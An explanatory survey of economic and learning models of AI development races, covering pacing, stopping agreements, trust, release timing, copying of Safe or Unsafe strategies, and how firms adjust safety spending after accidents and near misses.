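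Firms that follow the pacing strategy don't always end up pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. If they are further ahead, waiting for safety would cost them so much profit and expose them to so much danger that they prefer to race forever. Firms that start on the threshold pass this point after racing for only 0.12 units of time.

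Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe for everyone else. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing dangerously than by pacing. Each accepts the danger during its rival's turn in return for a turn of its own.

### Delays in seeing a rival's progress

All of this assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. With a deployment lag, a firm can build a lead in secret that no later response can take away. The rival will start racing when it finds out, but from behind.

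With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Racing in secret is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of time and 0.410 if the lag is 1. The two are equally valuable at a lag of about 0.61, and pacing breaks down at any longer lag. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing breaks down once the lag exceeds 0.09. Once the hazard reaches 1, pacing can last at any lag, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing ahead.

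If one unit of time is 30 years, the lags of 0.09 and 0.61 are about 2.6 and 18 years, so a lag of a few months would matter only when the hazard was just above the lower cutoff. If an industry's profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the tolerable lags would be a tenth as long.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest doing this through an outside evaluator that works inside the firm, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that assesses AI models. This would let firms sustain pacing at more levels of hazard, but it wouldn't ensure that they pace, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

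The time available for a response can also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two states, one of which is six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. Less warning time requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit of the agreement after about 19 months. Halving that cost would extend the agreement to about 32 months.

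### Stopping for good

A pacing firm can speed up again at any time, but in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms develop at full speed until they stop permanently. In the August version, Fudenberg and Koh justify the permanent stop by the cost of rebuilding the teams and infrastructure needed to restart. A firm that has stopped still earns profits from what it has built. The danger comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

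If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they will go no further than would a firm that wrongly believes its rival's technology will stay at its current level. Such a firm overestimates what it will gain by continuing, because it ignores the profits it will lose as the rival advances, but even it would stop once the hazard became high enough.

No equilibrium goes beyond that point. If one firm has already stopped there, its technology is frozen, so the other firm's calculation is correct and it stops too. If both are still active, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and follow at once. Stopping is then better than continuing, which would not be worthwhile even against a rival whose technology was frozen. There is also a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

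In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, and a firm's market share depends on its lead. If the lead has a moderate effect on market share, the lower limit is at 1.9 units of time, with a 44% probability of disaster by then, and the upper limit is at 3.5, with a 78% probability. In the equilibrium they construct for this case, both firms stop at the upper limit, so the race is limited but a disaster is still likely. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their technology, they would stop at 1.0, with a 22% probability of disaster.

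The limit also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If a system stayed dangerous after both firms had stopped, stopping would only prevent the hazard from growing. A severe but constant hazard would then give the firms no reason to stop. If firms could restart, threats to restart could prolong the race past the limit or persuade the firms to stop earlier.

### Doubts about a rival

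When news of a stop arrives late, each firm wants the other to stop first, because the first to stop loses ground while its rival keeps advancing until it has confirmation. This resembles a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by holding out but each hopes the other will give in. If news is fast, the firms go past the limit by an amount of roughly the same order as the average delay, but if it is slow enough, they may never stop.

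A worse problem arises when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and they call a firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust". In their example, the discount rate is 10% a year and the hazard is 1 a year (a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing). Per unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop immediately, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

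Suppose it takes two years on average to find out that a rival has stopped. The outcome then depends on trust as follows:

- If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%, neither ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- Above about 17%, rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability of this has an upper bound that falls as trust rises. At 50% trust, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4%.

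The thresholds are this low because a firm gains almost 9 more from a joint stop than from racing forever, and loses only 0.44 if it stops and its rival never does. If the hazard were smaller, the firms would need more trust.

Faster news has two opposite effects. If the firms intend to stop on the same date, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and faster news strengthens this temptation by reducing the loss from waiting. If one firm has to stop first and let the other follow, faster news helps because the first firm loses less ground before its rival responds. The table shows a firm's expected payoffs when it thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

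| Average delay before a firm detects a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first while the rival waits | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a monitoring delay of 3.3 years, stopping on the agreed date is better for each firm than waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, so the firms can stop together. With a delay of one year, waiting is better and the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse for a firm than racing forever, so both firms race until disaster strikes. With a delay of six months, stopping first is better than racing. The changes occur at delays of about 2.3 years and 7 months, so shortening the delay from above 2.3 years to somewhere between those values makes things worse.

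The recovery is only partial, because at a delay of six months Fudenberg and Koh's bound still allows a probability of up to 90% that two rational firms never stop, and even with instantaneous news the bound would be 30%. Raising trust to 50% would help these firms much more than any improvement in monitoring, even if news took two years to arrive.

### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

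The firms in these models know how dangerous their technology is. A firm that doesn't know also learns something about its own product from a rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a product now or spend one period on beta testing first. A test detects an unsafe product with some probability and never flags a safe one. A release shows for certain whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for its share of the damage and withdraws the product after one period.

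A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows. The two firms' risks may be correlated, for example because both build on similar AI models. Choi and colleagues assume that releasing an untested product loses money on average in the first period, so the firms have a reason to wait.

In one case, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the risks are perfectly correlated and tests are perfect. A monopolist with a safe product earns 1 per period, and liability for an unsafe product is also 1. The firms then learn nothing from early release that they could not learn from a test, and their combined earnings are highest if both wait. The table shows what one firm earns over the two periods.

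| Market share the early firm keeps | Both wait | It alone releases early | Its rival alone releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.225 | 0.305 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| 70% | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.175 |
| 60% | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.175 |

When the firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, since both firms release early although both would earn more by waiting. At 70%, each firm prefers to do what its rival does, so there is one equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both release early. The firms may then rush only because each fears missing out. At 60%, both firms wait.

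Correlated risks make the race to the bottom more likely. If the risks in the first row were independent, the chance that both products are safe would fall from 45% to 20%. An early market lead is useful mainly when both products are safe, so releasing early would become less attractive, and waiting would also be an equilibrium.

With imperfect tests, competition can have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance of an unsafe product is 60%, tests detect three quarters of unsafe products, and the early firm keeps only 55% of the market. The risks are still perfectly correlated, so one firm's release shows whether both products are safe. Each firm earns 0.100 if both release early and 0.069 if both wait. But a firm that waits while its rival releases earns 0.180, and the rival earns 0.020. Each firm would rather learn from the other's release, so both wait and earn less than if both had released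 early.

Early release is too rare here only from the firms' point of view. In the same example, waiting is better for society if the harm from an unsafe product exceeds about 1.2 times the benefit that a safe one brings to firms and consumers in one period. The firms' reluctance to go first may therefore be useful when the potential harm is catastrophic.

Choi and colleagues also vary the risk while keeping liability at 1 and giving both periods equal weight. As the chance of an unsafe product rises from 50%, the problem tends to change from a race to the bottom into too little early release. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate. A moderately risky product may therefore be more vulnerable to a race than a very risky one.

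Liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's. Choi and colleagues calculate that, to do this, a firm's liability should equal the total harm divided by the ratio of social benefit to profit. If an unsafe product does harm of 12, and a safe one brings 1 in profit and 2 in benefits to consumers, the social benefit is 3 and the right liability is 4. But liability at this level doesn't remove the incentive to get ahead of a rival. The model also leaves out investment in safety, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, so it can predict whether a firm will delay a release but not how much it will spend on safety.

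### What the firms have to work out

These results require firms to know and calculate a great deal. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader choosing its speed needs to know how profits and the hazard depend on capability, and how fast safety is advancing. It also has to work out what its rival would do in every position the race could reach, including those neither firm expects. The rival has to make the same calculations, and each has to be confident that the other has done so.

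The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* requires common knowledge that both firms are rational, meaning that each firm knows this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. A firm stops there only because it expects its rival to notice and draw the right conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, but the chain of reasoning gets longer. With five firms, the first to stop must expect a second to stop, which must expect a third to stop, and so on to the last.

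Pacing can also fail when firms disagree about the danger. Suppose that in the pacing example one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9, and each knows what the other believes. The first firm expects at least 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races whatever its rival does. The second would prefer that both pace, but at a hazard of 0.9 its best reply to a firm that always races is to race as well. Pacing fails even though each firm sees everything its rival does and neither miscalculates. Even with an accurate estimate of the hazard, an analyst could not predict their behaviour without knowing what each firm believes about the hazard and about its rival's beliefs.

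## Modelling firms that copy successful rivals

A firm that cannot work out what its rivals believe can still see which of them earn more and copy them. Han and colleagues use this process, called social learning, to predict how many firms develop safely. The firms in their model do not need to estimate the danger or form expectations about anyone's plans.

### The copying procedure

The model starts with a population of firms, usually 100, each with a strategy such as always Safe or always Unsafe. Every firm races every other firm in pairs, and its payoff is its average over those races. The average already counts the races that end in a setback, so luck plays no part in the comparison that follows. One firm, picked at random, compares its payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another random firm, and adopts that firm's strategy with probability

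1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β is the selection strength. At β = 0, the firm ignores payoffs and copies the other firm half the time. As β grows, the firm becomes almost certain to copy a firm that earns more and almost certain not to copy one that earns less.

Suppose half of 100 firms are Safe, the risk of a setback is 0.5, and Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as Safe development. In the units of the reference race, the average payoff is then 0.25 for a Safe firm and 0.56 for an Unsafe one. Han and colleagues typically set β at 0.1 and use a prize worth 100 per step, so the gap is about 32 on their scale. A Safe firm that looks at an Unsafe one has a 96% chance of switching, while an Unsafe firm that looks at a Safe one has a 4% chance. If β were 0.01, the chances would be 58% and 42%.

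Occasionally a firm picks a strategy at random instead of copying. Without these random changes, a population that had become uniform would stay uniform forever. Han and colleagues assume the changes are rare enough that each newly introduced strategy dies out or takes over before the next change occurs. The population is then nearly always all Safe or all Unsafe, and the long-run share of Safe is the fraction of time it spends all Safe. That share depends on how likely a single Safe firm is to convert an Unsafe population, compared with how likely a single Unsafe firm is to convert a Safe one.

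*Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) gives an exact formula for the ratio of these two probabilities. For 100 firms in the reference race, with s = 1.5 and the prize on Han and colleagues' scale, the formula implies the following long-run shares of Safe.

| Risk of a setback | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
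| 0.75 | 41% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Stronger selection makes the change from Unsafe to Safe more abrupt, but it happens between 0.75 and 0.8 in every column.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold follows from risk dominance. Of two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one whose action pays better against a rival equally likely to choose either action. Against such a rival, a Safe firm in the reference race gets 1/2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1/4. An Unsafe firm gets q half the time and q/2 otherwise, an average of 3q/4. Safe therefore pays better when q is below 1/3. Since q = s(1 − p), this means

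p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 0.78 for s = 1.5.

An even chance matters because of how a population moves between equilibria. At a risk of 0.7, a lone Unsafe firm among Safe ones earns less than they do, and so does a lone Safe firm among Unsafe ones. But Unsafe firms earn more once 18 of the 100 firms are Unsafe, while Safe firms don't earn more until 83 are Safe. Chance is much more likely to produce 18 deviating firms than 83, so the population spends almost all its time Unsafe even though all-Safe is an equilibrium. At a risk of 0.8, the thresholds are 57 Unsafe firms and 44 Safe firms, so chance is more likely to move the population to Safe than away from it.

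Antal and colleagues warn that the long run can be very long. With β = 0.1 and a risk of 0.8, a single Safe firm has a probability of about 3 in 10 million billion of taking over an Unsafe population. An industry that started out Unsafe would in practice stay Unsafe, despite the 100% long-run share in the table. For a forecast at this level of risk, the starting mix therefore matters more than the long-run share. If half the firms start out Safe, copying leads to Safe. Frequent experimentation would make it easier for the industry to switch between Safe and Unsafe, but Antal and colleagues prove that it would not change which strategy is more common on average.

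### Better for all, but not copied

Two levels of risk divide races into three zones: the level above which firms earn more if all are Safe (0.33 for s = 1.5) and the copying threshold (0.78). Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, firms do best if all are Unsafe, and copying favours Unsafe. Between 0.33 and 0.78, in the dilemma zone, all firms would earn more if all were Safe, but copying still favours Unsafe. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, firms do best if all are Safe, and copying favours Safe.

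The table shows how this happens among 100 firms at a risk of 0.6.

| Unsafe firms | Average payoff of a Safe firm | Average payoff of an Unsafe firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.600 |
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.452 |
| 95 | 0.020 | 0.315 |
| 100 | – | 0.300 |

Firms usually switch to the strategy with the higher payoff, yet the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because each firm compares its payoff with other firms' current payoffs and never with what everyone received when all were Safe. Unsafe also spreads quickly. With β = 0.1, and if chance is ignored, it grows from 1 firm to 99 after each firm has made about 14 comparisons on average.

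### Near and distant prizes

These thresholds apply when the prize is close enough to outweigh product income. Product income dominates in the race of a million steps. With Han and colleagues' usual values and no chance of detection, two Safe firms then earn 1 each per step, and two Unsafe firms earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk. The firms therefore prefer all-Safe when the risk is above 0.5, but copying selects always Safe over always Unsafe only when it is above 0.64. The dilemma remains between these two values, a much narrower range than when the prize dominates.

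This changes if customers detect and reject an Unsafe firm's product at half the steps. Two Unsafe firms then earn only 1.5(1 − p) each, so firms do better if all are Safe when the risk is above 0.33. But copying now selects Safe at every level of risk, because a Safe firm collects all the product income whenever its Unsafe rival is caught. At a risk of 0.1, the firms end up earning 1 each per step, when they would earn 1.35 if both were Unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may need encouragement when prizes are distant, but they consider only the firms' earnings.

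This applies only to very long races. At a risk of 0.6 with a 10% chance of detection, always Safe overtakes always Unsafe at about 22,000 steps, where the prize is worth 0.46 per step and products bring in 4. To use this result, an analyst needs to know how the final prize compares with what firms can earn on the way to it, but not what a "step" is in a real industry.

### Matching a rival's last move

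Han and colleagues' conditionally safe strategy starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Such matching protects cooperation in many repeated games, but not in a race for a near prize. The conditionally safe firm falls half a step behind an Unsafe rival at the first step, matches its speed from then on, and never catches up. It loses the whole prize, as an always-Safe firm would, and the threshold stays at 0.78. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, likewise find that adding the strategy does not make short races safer. A threat to match works much better when firms play the reference race repeatedly, because each round then has its own prize.

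The conditional strategy does well when the prize is distant, because one slow step then matters little. Without detection, it beats always Unsafe at any risk above 0.25, whereas always Safe does so only above 0.64. Part of this advantage is an artefact of Han and colleagues' payoff formula, which leaves out the risk from the conditional firm's own unsafe steps, even though that firm plays Unsafe at almost every step against an Unsafe rival. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would be 0.5, the same level at which the firms start to prefer that all of them play Safe.

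*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a strategy that starts Unsafe and then matches its rival. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and a single unsafe round is enough to stay ahead of an always-Safe rival to the end. If developing unsafely in every round carried a 60% risk, one unsafe round in nine would carry less than 7%. With fairly strong selection, always Unsafe is the most common strategy when the maximum risk is 10%, the strategy that starts Unsafe is the most common at 60%, and the conditionally safe strategy is the most common at 90%. Two firms that both start Unsafe and then match each other stay Unsafe throughout, so the result at 60% is not a compromise between speed and safety.

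In the reference race, all-Safe is an equilibrium at high risk only because firms must choose one action for the whole race. In a race of 100 steps at a risk of 0.9, a firm that could skip safety once would run a risk of 0.9% and take the entire prize from an always-Safe rival. A conditionally safe rival would skip safety at the next step and catch up. Conditional strategies don't lower the threshold for safety in short races, but they may be needed to deter safe firms from skipping safety.

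### Networks and unequal firms

In the basic model, every firm races every other and can copy any of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead put firms on a network whose links determine which rivals each firm races and can copy. The results barely changed on a grid of 1,024 firms with four neighbours each. But on scale-free networks, where most firms have a few links and a small number of hubs have many, unsafe development became less common at almost every combination of speed and risk. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. These networks had 1,000 firms with an average of four links each, and the improvement was greater when a firm's rivals also tended to race each other.

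Hubs, the firms with many rivals, matter because Cimpeanu and colleagues add up a firm's payoffs over all its races. At a risk of 0.5, an Unsafe hub with 50 Safe rivals earns 37.5. A firm with four rivals can earn at most 3, so the smaller firms copy the hub. Once they are all Unsafe too, the hub earns only 18.75. A Safe hub whose rivals copy it earns 25. Hubs therefore do better over time by being Safe, and in the simulations they were the safer firms when the prize was near.

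When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's payoff by its number of links, the safety advantage of unequal firms over equal ones almost vanished. That advantage therefore depends on firms copying whoever earns most in total, rather than whoever earns most per race. If managers discount a large firm's profits for its size, unequal firms are hardly any safer than equal ones in this model.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also committed some firms to staying Safe permanently, starting with the hubs, the firms with the most connections. In races for a near prize at a risk of 0.5, committing the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development among the other firms, but committing less connected firms as well soon added little. With a distant prize, committing one firm in 1,000, the largest hub, was usually enough to make the whole population Safe, even where the firms would have earned more by taking risks.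 Without a network, committing 10% of firms had very little effect. At a risk of 0.5, Safe firms earn less than Unsafe ones whatever the mix of the two, so other firms have no reason to copy the committed ones.

### An industry with a handful of leaders

Few technology races have 100 leading firms. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes the model's 100 players as development teams, which may be companies or nations, all in a single contest. In The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, the modellers add that there are hundreds of AI races with different goals, from marketing software to military hardware. On this reading, the population represents participants in many separate races who learn from one another. This reading also answers the objection that firms racing for a single, final prize have no finished races to learn from.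 But the model gives every firm the same speed advantage and the same risk, and a marketing firm that copied a weapons developer would be copying a choice made for a different problem.

If the population is instead the few leading firms, copying becomes less favourable to safety. For paired races among N firms, the condition of Antal and colleagues becomes

p > 1 − (N − 2)/((3N − 2)s).

Han and colleagues separately studied races among several teams drawn from a large population. With N teams in each race, their threshold is 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The table applies both conditions to s = 1.5 and adds the case where the whole industry is in one race.

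| Firms in the population | Firms in each race | Risk above which copying favours Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 5 | Never |

In the last row, as soon as one firm is Unsafe, the Safe firms earn nothing and the Unsafe firm earns something, however small, so copying favours Unsafe unless disaster is certain. The same is true with two firms. In the five-firm race, firms that worked out their best replies could all stay Safe at risks above 0.87, but firms that only compare themselves with each other could not.

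This result again depends on assuming that a Safe firm gets nothing when its Unsafe rival fails. If the Safe firm took the prize in that case, copying between two firms would favour Safe at risks above s/(1 + s), or 0.6. In an industry with a few leaders, what happens to the prize after a failure may therefore matter more than the exact size of the risk.

The model also requires firms to see what they are copying. Han and colleagues let customers detect unsafe development only some of the time, but a firm that copies a rival always knows the rival's strategy. If firms misread Safe as Unsafe as often as the reverse, the long-run shares would move towards one half, but the threshold would not change. Deliberate concealment would be a bigger problem, because a firm that copied the published safety policy of a rival that secretly cut corners would become safer without gaining the speed that made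 the rival successful. Predictions from copying are therefore more plausible for visible choices, such as the time between releases, than for internal testing.

Failures can disappear from view as well. The model's firms compare averages that include every setback, but real managers may mostly hear about the companies that survived. Suppose they judge Unsafe development by the average earnings of the firms they can still see, and only a fraction v of failed firms remains visible. The threshold then becomes

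p > (3s − 1)/(3s − 1 + v).

With s = 1.5, Unsafe looks better until the risk reaches 0.78 if every failure is visible, 0.88 if half are and 0.97 if a tenth are. If none are, Unsafe looks better at any risk, because the only visible Unsafe firms are survivors that earned the full reward for speed. Failures partly offset this effect by leaving fewer Unsafe firms to copy.

The modellers respond to some of these objections. Cimpeanu and colleagues point to laboratory experiments in which people's choices fit copying rules of this type, and the selection strength and random changes in the model allow for mistakes. Neither point addresses errors that all go in one direction, as they do when failures are hidden. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races involve many actors, public signals and concern for reputation, and that firms may learn in more varied ways than the model allows.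 Han adds that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners are usually missing early in a technology's development, when a forecast would be most useful. Without such data, an analyst can't tell whether an industry is above or below 0.78, but can still use the model to predict whether a change, such as hiding failures or adding competitors, would raise or lower safety.

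## Modelling firms that learn from their own results

A firm can also learn without watching its rivals. If it cuts safety spending and does well, it can cut it again, whatever the others did. This takes less information than copying, but the firm has only its own record to learn from.

### Repeating what has paid

In reinforcement learning, a player repeats actions that paid well. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, give each action a propensity, a number that grows with the payoffs the action has brought. After each round, the player adds the payoff x to the propensity of the action it has just used:

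new propensity = old propensity + x.

The other propensities stay the same. The probability of choosing an action is its propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities.

Suppose a firm plays the reference race repeatedly, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 50% risk of a setback. It starts with a propensity of 1 for each action. The firm learns from the payoffs it actually receives, not from average payoffs, so playing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns it 1.5 if there is no setback and 0 if there is one.

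| Round | What happens | Payoff | Propensity for Safe | Propensity for Unsafe | Chance of Unsafe next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe against Safe, no setback | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 2 | Unsafe against Unsafe, no setback | 0.75 | 1 | 3.25 | 76% |
| 3 | Unsafe against Safe, setback | 0 | 1 | 3.25 | 76% |

The setback in round 3 has no effect, because a payoff of 0 adds nothing to either propensity. The firm can learn from a disaster only if the modeller enters the loss as a negative number or compares each payoff with some standard.

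Early results also change the probabilities more than later ones, because the same payoff has less effect once the propensities are large. Roth and Erev wanted this property, since psychologists find that learning is usually fast at first and then slows. In one variant, they shrink all propensities by the same small percentage after each round, which keeps new results influential. But this shrinking leaves the ratio between propensities unchanged, so a setback still doesn't make Unsafe less likely.

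Roth and Erev compared simulated players that followed their learning rules with people who played three simple games ten times each. In two of the games, both the people and the simulated players moved towards equilibrium. In the third, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, neither did. This is good evidence that the rules describe how people learn in short games with a result in every round, but it is weaker evidence about firms' safety spending, because a firm may wait decades for its first accident.

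In later tests, *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* generally rejected pure reinforcement in favour of a mixed rule that also counts what other actions would have earned, at about half weight. In round 3, Safe would have earned 0.5, so this rule would add 0.25 to the propensity for Safe. The setback would then make the firm more careful, provided it could work out what Safe would have earned.

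### Searching when results fall short

Cyert and March's aspiration level provides a standard for judging results. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write their updating rule as

new target = a₁ × old target + a₂ × own last result + a₃ × comparable firms' last result,

where the three weights add up to 1.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 on the firm's old profit target, 0.3 on its own profit and 0.2 on the profit of comparable firms. A firm with a target of 10 earns 8, while comparable firms earn 12. Its new target is 5 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 9.8. If profits stay the same, the target settles at 9.6, and the firm keeps missing it. If it ignored other firms, its target would fall to 8 and it would stop looking for improvements. The profits of comparable firms can keep a firm searching even if it does not know how those firms earned them.

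The formula is convenient but may not be the most accurate. Sinha and colleagues tested it on teams of business students who ran simulated battery companies and stated their own sales targets. Models that allowed different responses above and below the target fitted better.

How quickly a firm updates its target determines how long it stays dissatisfied. Greve (2002) explores this in *Sticky Aspirations*. Suppose a firm compares itself only with its own past, and its yearly profit falls permanently from 10 to 8. If the old target has a weight of 0.5 in each year's update, the shortfall shrinks from 2 to 0.5 in two years. With a weight of 0.9, this takes about 13 years.

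Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, reports that firms below their targets change strategy, innovate and invest more. However, an improvement in results often reduces the rate of change considerably, while an equally large decline barely raises it. A model in which firms react equally to good and bad news will therefore tend to predict too much change after bad news.

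Falling short of its target can also make a firm more cautious. In a model by James March and Zur Shapira (1992), managers shift their attention between the target and the survival point, below which the firm fails. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, applied this idea to factory expansion at 11 Japanese shipbuilders. As results fell further below the target, small firms took less risk, while large firms took more risk or didn't change. This finding is hard to apply to safety because, although both expanding a factory and cutting safety add risk, only cutting safety saves money. A small firm trying to preserve its cash might well cut safety.

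A firm that misses a target starts searching for a solution near the problem, so its response largely depends on which target it missed. Managers look at safety after an accident, but after a late release they look at development and may shorten testing. In a race, late releases and lost customers are likely to be much more common than accidents. If five firms all aim for first place, four are missing that target at any time.

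Setting high targets may still be good for performance. Denrell and Marengo (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, find that when firms judge themselves by rank, the best target can rise as their industry becomes more turbulent. Their result concerns long-run performance, not safety.

### Why rare accidents mislead

Suppose a safety programme costs 1 a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 2% chance of happening each year and cost 100. The programme saves 2 a year on average, twice its cost. A firm without it has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of going ten years without an accident. If it does, it ends the decade 10 ahead of a firm that bought the programme, and its own experience gives it no evidence that the programme was worth buying. The firm with the programme has no accidents either, so it can't tell whether its spending prevented one.

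About 17% of the firms without the programme have exactly one accident in the decade. Judging by their own records, these firms would put the risk at 10% a year, while the accident-free firms would put it at zero. The average estimate across all firms matches the true risk of 2%, but no firm's own estimate is close to it.

Firms make a mistake when they treat a short safety record as if it were a long one. A firm should learn very little from ten years without an accident. If it initially thought yearly accident risks of 1% and 2% were equally likely, those ten years should raise its confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%.

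People make similar mistakes in the laboratory, as Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students choices between risky options. Half read the probabilities, and the other half pressed a button to see sample outcomes from each option, as often as they liked. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which resembles the choice between paying for safety and risking an accident. Among the students who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled.

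The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both options. Across all the choices, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. Some researchers think these unrepresentative samples explain the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also give too little weight to the rare events they do see. The difference matters to a forecaster because a larger pool of accident data would correct the unrepresentative samples but not necessarily the underweighting.

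The problem is worse when an accident destroys the firm. Every firm still in the race then has a clean record, whatever the risk.

### Giving up after one bad result

Learning from results can also make a firm too cautious. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) describe a "hot stove effect" in which learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and new options that happen to start badly. This happens because, as Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, a learner who overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates an option avoids it and never finds out.

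Suppose each use of a new safety practice is equally likely to gain a firm 3 or lose it 1, an average gain of 1. The firm drops the practice as soon as its results add up to a loss. Half of all firms then drop it after the first use, and about 54% drop it eventually. If firms always tried the practice twice before judging it, only about 33% would ever drop it, but they would also try bad practices twice. Denrell and March find more generally that slower or less precise learning protects good options but prolongs the use of bad ones.

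An early accident could put a firm off fast development too. But if the yearly risk is 2%, only one firm in 50 has an accident in its first year of cutting corners. A new safety practice can cause a delay the first time a firm uses it, while the accident it prevents may be decades away. So the hot stove effect and the neglect of rare accidents can both reduce safety spending.

### Quiet years and accidents

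Under these rules, a firm that trims its safety budget in a year without accidents saves money and sees no harm, so it trims again. An accident is a clear failure, so the firm then spends more. If no more accidents follow, it starts trimming again.

Suppose a firm never lets safety fall below some minimum share of its budget. It cuts any spending above the minimum by 10% a year, and adds 20 percentage points after an accident. Ten years after an accident, 7 of the 20 points remain, and after 20 years 2.4 remain. With a 2% yearly risk, accidents are 50 years apart on average, so the firm spends most of its time close to the minimum. Its average spending above the minimum is

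(chance of an accident × size of the increase) / rate of trimming = 0.02 × 20 / 0.1 = 4 points.

If accidents happened once every ten years and caused the same reaction, the average would be 20 points. A firm that learns this way may be better protected against frequent minor accidents than against a rare catastrophe. Successful safety work also prevents some of the accidents that keep the budget up.

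Raising safety spending after an accident can be a sound response to new evidence. A firm that thought yearly accident risks of 1% and 2% equally likely should raise its confidence in the higher figure to 67% after one accident. Ten years without another accident should then lower that confidence only to 64%. A rapid decline in spending is therefore better evidence of a crude learning rule than the earlier increase, as long as the danger hasn't changed.

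The decline in safety spending also depends on the firm being able to cut a little at a time. A firm that trims its safety budget keeps getting new results at each lower level. But if a firm cancels a dangerous product, it gets no new results from that product, and the hot stove effect predicts that it will not try the product again.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. If there are ten near misses for every accident, a firm with a 2% yearly risk of an accident has about a 20% yearly chance of a near miss. Over ten years, it has an 89% chance of seeing at least one near miss, compared with an 18% chance of seeing an accident. A firm that paid attention to near misses could learn about the danger much sooner than one that learned only from accidents.

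In reinforcement learning, a near miss counts as a success. If the table's first round had included a near miss, the firm would still have earned 1.5, and its propensity for Unsafe would have risen by the same amount. Under an aspiration rule, a near miss counts as a failure if the firm has a target for near misses. If each one added 5 points to safety spending in the budget example, average spending above the minimum would rise from 4 points to 14.

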